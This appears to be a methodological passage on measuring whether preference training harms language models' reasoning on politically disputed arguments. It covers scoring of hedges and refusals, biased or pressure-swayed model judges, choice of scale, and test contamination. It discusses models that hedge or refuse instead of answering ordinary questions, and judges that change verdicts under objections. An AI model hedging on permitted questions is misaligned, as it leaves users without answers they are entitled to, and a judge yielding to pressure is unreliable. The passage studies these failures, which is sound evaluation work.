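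Even when two tests both force a choice, a model's results can depend on what the choice is about. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found that their answers agreed more with left-wing members of parliament than with right-wing ones. Nine leading models also voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two of them voted "no" on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Those two seem averse to change rather than partisan, which resembles the preference for "no" and for inaction in the moral dilemmas.

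The simplest control is to use both closed and open-ended questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does this because models may tend to agree with whatever a multiple-choice item states. To test reasoning, one could ask "Does the conclusion follow?" in one conversation and request a short written assessment of the same argument in another. If tuning lowers the score in only one format, it has more likely changed how the model answers than how well it reasons.

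### Hedges and refusals

Testers often count a hedged answer as an error or exclude it from the score, and either practice can mislead. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester gives 100 disputed arguments to a model before preference training and to three possible versions of it afterwards.

| Version | Commits to an answer | Right | Score if hedges count as errors | Accuracy when it commits |
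|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96 | 72 | 72% | 75% |
| After, hedges more on all items | 64 | 48 | 48% | 75% |
| After, reasons worse | 96 | 48 | 48% | 50% |
| After, hedges mostly on hard items | 64 | 60 | 60% | 94% |

The version that hedges on all kinds of item and the version that reasons worse both score 48% overall, but they differ in accuracy among committed answers. That measure can make a model that hedges selectively look better than it is. In the last row, this accuracy rises from 75% to 94% only because the model has stopped answering 20 arguments it used to get wrong, along with 12 it used to get right.

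A tester can check whether reasoning improved by comparing the versions on the items both answered. The last version answered 64 items and got 60 right. If none of its other answers changed, the earlier version also got 60 of those 64 right, so reasoning has not improved. The tester should then ask the hedged items again and require an answer. If the version that hedges on all kinds of items gets 27 of its 36 hedged items right, it is as accurate on them as on the rest, while 18 right would be no better than guessing.

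Published studies differ in how they treat non-answers. Oh and Demberg discarded replies such as "I cannot choose between the two cases" and excluded Llama 2 13B because it gave such replies to most dilemmas, although they think declining is the best response. In the table of common-sense scores, "Sorry, I don't know" evidently counted as a wrong answer.

An answer that doesn't fit the format may be an argument rather than a refusal. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers to the Political Compass Test. In 63 the model argued for both sides, in 22 it argued for one side, and in only six did it refuse. A study that counted all 100 as refusals would have missed 22 arguments it could have scored. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for bias between countries in international conflicts, labels each answer as no refusal, a partial refusal or a full refusal, and records whether the answer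 rejects the premise.

For most purposes, it is best to report both how often a model commits to an answer and how accurate it is when it does. The commitment rate matters in itself because someone who asks whether an argument about the death penalty is valid isn't helped by a remark on how complex the issue is, even if the model could have answered.

### Missing answers and biased judges

Unlike a question about logical validity, an essay on abortion has no right answer that a program can check, so researchers usually have another language model judge it. If the judge was trained on similar preferences, it may fail to penalize the weak arguments that the model under test makes. Worse reasoning could then leave the score unchanged or even raise it.

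*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen to cover a range of political leanings and tested them on three control answers. On a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning, the clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5 instead of zero. The judges differed very little on the balanced answer, which could mean that they share a slight lean or that the answer had one.

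Averaging over several judges can't remove a bias they all share. If that bias shifted every score equally, it would cancel in a comparison of the same model before and after tuning, but it may instead depend on the content. For example, if a judge overrates arguments for one side, and tuning makes the model argue for that side more often, its scores will rise without any improvement in its reasoning.

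Model judges can also be unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks. Meaningless changes to the prompt, such as adding random characters, altered 2–9% of verdicts on average. Sustained scripted objections altered 25–71%, and objections that another model adapted to the conversation altered 62–91%. Where the right verdict was known, most of the changes were for the worse. The political items had no agreed answer, so changes to those verdicts couldn't be classed as better or worse.

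In ordinary grading, nobody argues with the judge, so the figure of 2–9% is more relevant. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates may be lower elsewhere. Under pressure, judges tended to move in one direction when they had two options and in the opposite direction on the same items when they had a five-point scale, which matters when choosing a scale.

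As controls, *Poli-Bias* used a main judge (Claude Opus 4.5) from a different developer than the models it scored, repeated the scoring with a second judge, hid the names of the countries and compared some verdicts with those of people. Both judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference. These results are reassuring, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) examined 12 kinds of bias in judges and found that even strong models remained highly susceptible to several.

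To check whether the judge favors one side in political reasoning, a tester could mix arguments known to be valid or invalid in with the material it judges. Each side would get the same number of arguments, half of them valid. Suppose the judge rates 40% of the invalid arguments against the death penalty as sound, but only 15% of the invalid arguments for it. The tester would then need to correct the judge's verdicts on the tuned model's essays, or drop it and rely on the validity questions.

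### Unequal difficulty and the choice of scale

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 92% on neutral arguments after tuning, and from 60% to 50% on disputed ones. The drop in percentage points is larger on the disputed arguments, 10 against 3. But the relative increase in errors is larger on the neutral arguments, where errors rise by 60%, from 5 in 100 to 8, compared with 25% on the disputed arguments, from 40 in 100 to 50.

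Statisticians often measure such changes in log-odds. If *p* is the share of right answers, the log-odds are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In log-odds, neutral accuracy fell from 2.94 to 2.44, a loss of 0.50, while disputed accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0, a loss of 0.41. Neutral reasoning therefore fell slightly more by this measure.

The log-odds scale is a natural choice if we assume that a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. A general loss of ability then lowers the log-odds equally on every question, but accuracy falls most where it is near 50%. A loss of 0.45 would lower accuracy from 95% to 92.4% on neutral questions and from 60% to 48.9% on disputed ones. One small general loss would therefore produce almost exactly the scores in the example, with no special effect on political questions.

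That assumption fails if guessing earns marks. Random guessing scores about 50% on a yes-or-no test, so the model in the example has lost all its ability to judge disputed arguments. A rough correction for guessing, 2*p* − 1, changes the neutral scores to 90% and 84% and the disputed scores to 20% and zero, so disputed reasoning again looks much worse. The right scale depends on how the test works, and researchers should choose it before seeing the results.

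Clinical psychologists have long faced the same problem. Loren and Jean Chapman argued in 1973 that patients who are somewhat worse at everything can appear to have a specific deficit, because they do worst on whichever test best separates more able from less able people. How well a test does this depends partly on its difficulty. The Chapmans recommended choosing tests that separate healthy people equally well before comparing patients. Geoffrey Loftus added in 1978 that rescaling the scores may remove a difference between two effects, unless the results cross over.

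For language models, a researcher could choose neutral arguments on which the SFT version also scores about 60%. These arguments should have as many steps as the disputed ones, because errors accumulate over steps. The researcher should select them using a separate test run or a different set of models, not the run that supplies the "before" scores. Some items look hard in one run only because the model happened to get them wrong, and scores on those items would rise in the next run.

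Some results hold on any reasonable scale. In the invented triple-difference example, neutral reasoning improved and disputed reasoning got worse, and both changes keep their direction on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. The triple difference is also negative in log-odds, at −0.44. A result that changes sign between the two scales, like the one with 95% and 60%, is weak evidence of a selective loss.

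### Several causes in one released model

A finished assistant has usually also been trained with SFT and RLVR, which its base model has not. If RLVR improves only neutral reasoning, the gap between neutral and disputed reasoning widens even though neither has got worse. A commercial chatbot usually also has a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. If those instructions require neutrality on political topics, the chatbot may hedge on an argument that the same model would assess correctly without them.

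Testing the versions saved just before and just after preference training rules out these causes, provided that both have the same system prompt or none. The mix of subjects in the preference data could still affect the scores. When Yang and colleagues used preference data about mathematics, DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 75.1% to 77.3%, while accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 58.9% to 57.2%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. If the effect is real, preference data with a lot of mathematics and little politics could widen the gap through gains in mathematics alone. This is one reason to include separate training arms for neutral and disputed preferences.

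Test questions may also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Public sets such as GSM8K are much more likely to leak than newly written political arguments. Suppose a model gets 70% of the neutral items right, and tuning then exposes it to a fifth of them. If it now gets all of those right and is no better at the rest, its neutral score rises to 76%. Disputed reasoning then appears to have fallen 6 points relative to neutral reasoning, although the model's reasoning has not changed.

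Searching the training data for exact copies of test items doesn't catch every leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites studies where paraphrased test items got past such searches, and where test material reached models through other datasets derived from it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fuller check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

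*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) used rewards to train a model to judge whether evidence is sufficient. The 1,063 training prompts came from the same task families as the test prompts, and the paper acknowledges that it documents no check for overlap between individual items, apart from five held-out claims. The model may have learned to judge evidence in general, or only to handle the kinds of examples it saw in training.

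Writing new items is the safest protection against contamination, and the neutral items have to be as new as the disputed ones. If a researcher compares newly written arguments about the death penalty with a public arithmetic test, the model may score higher on the arithmetic because it saw those questions in training.
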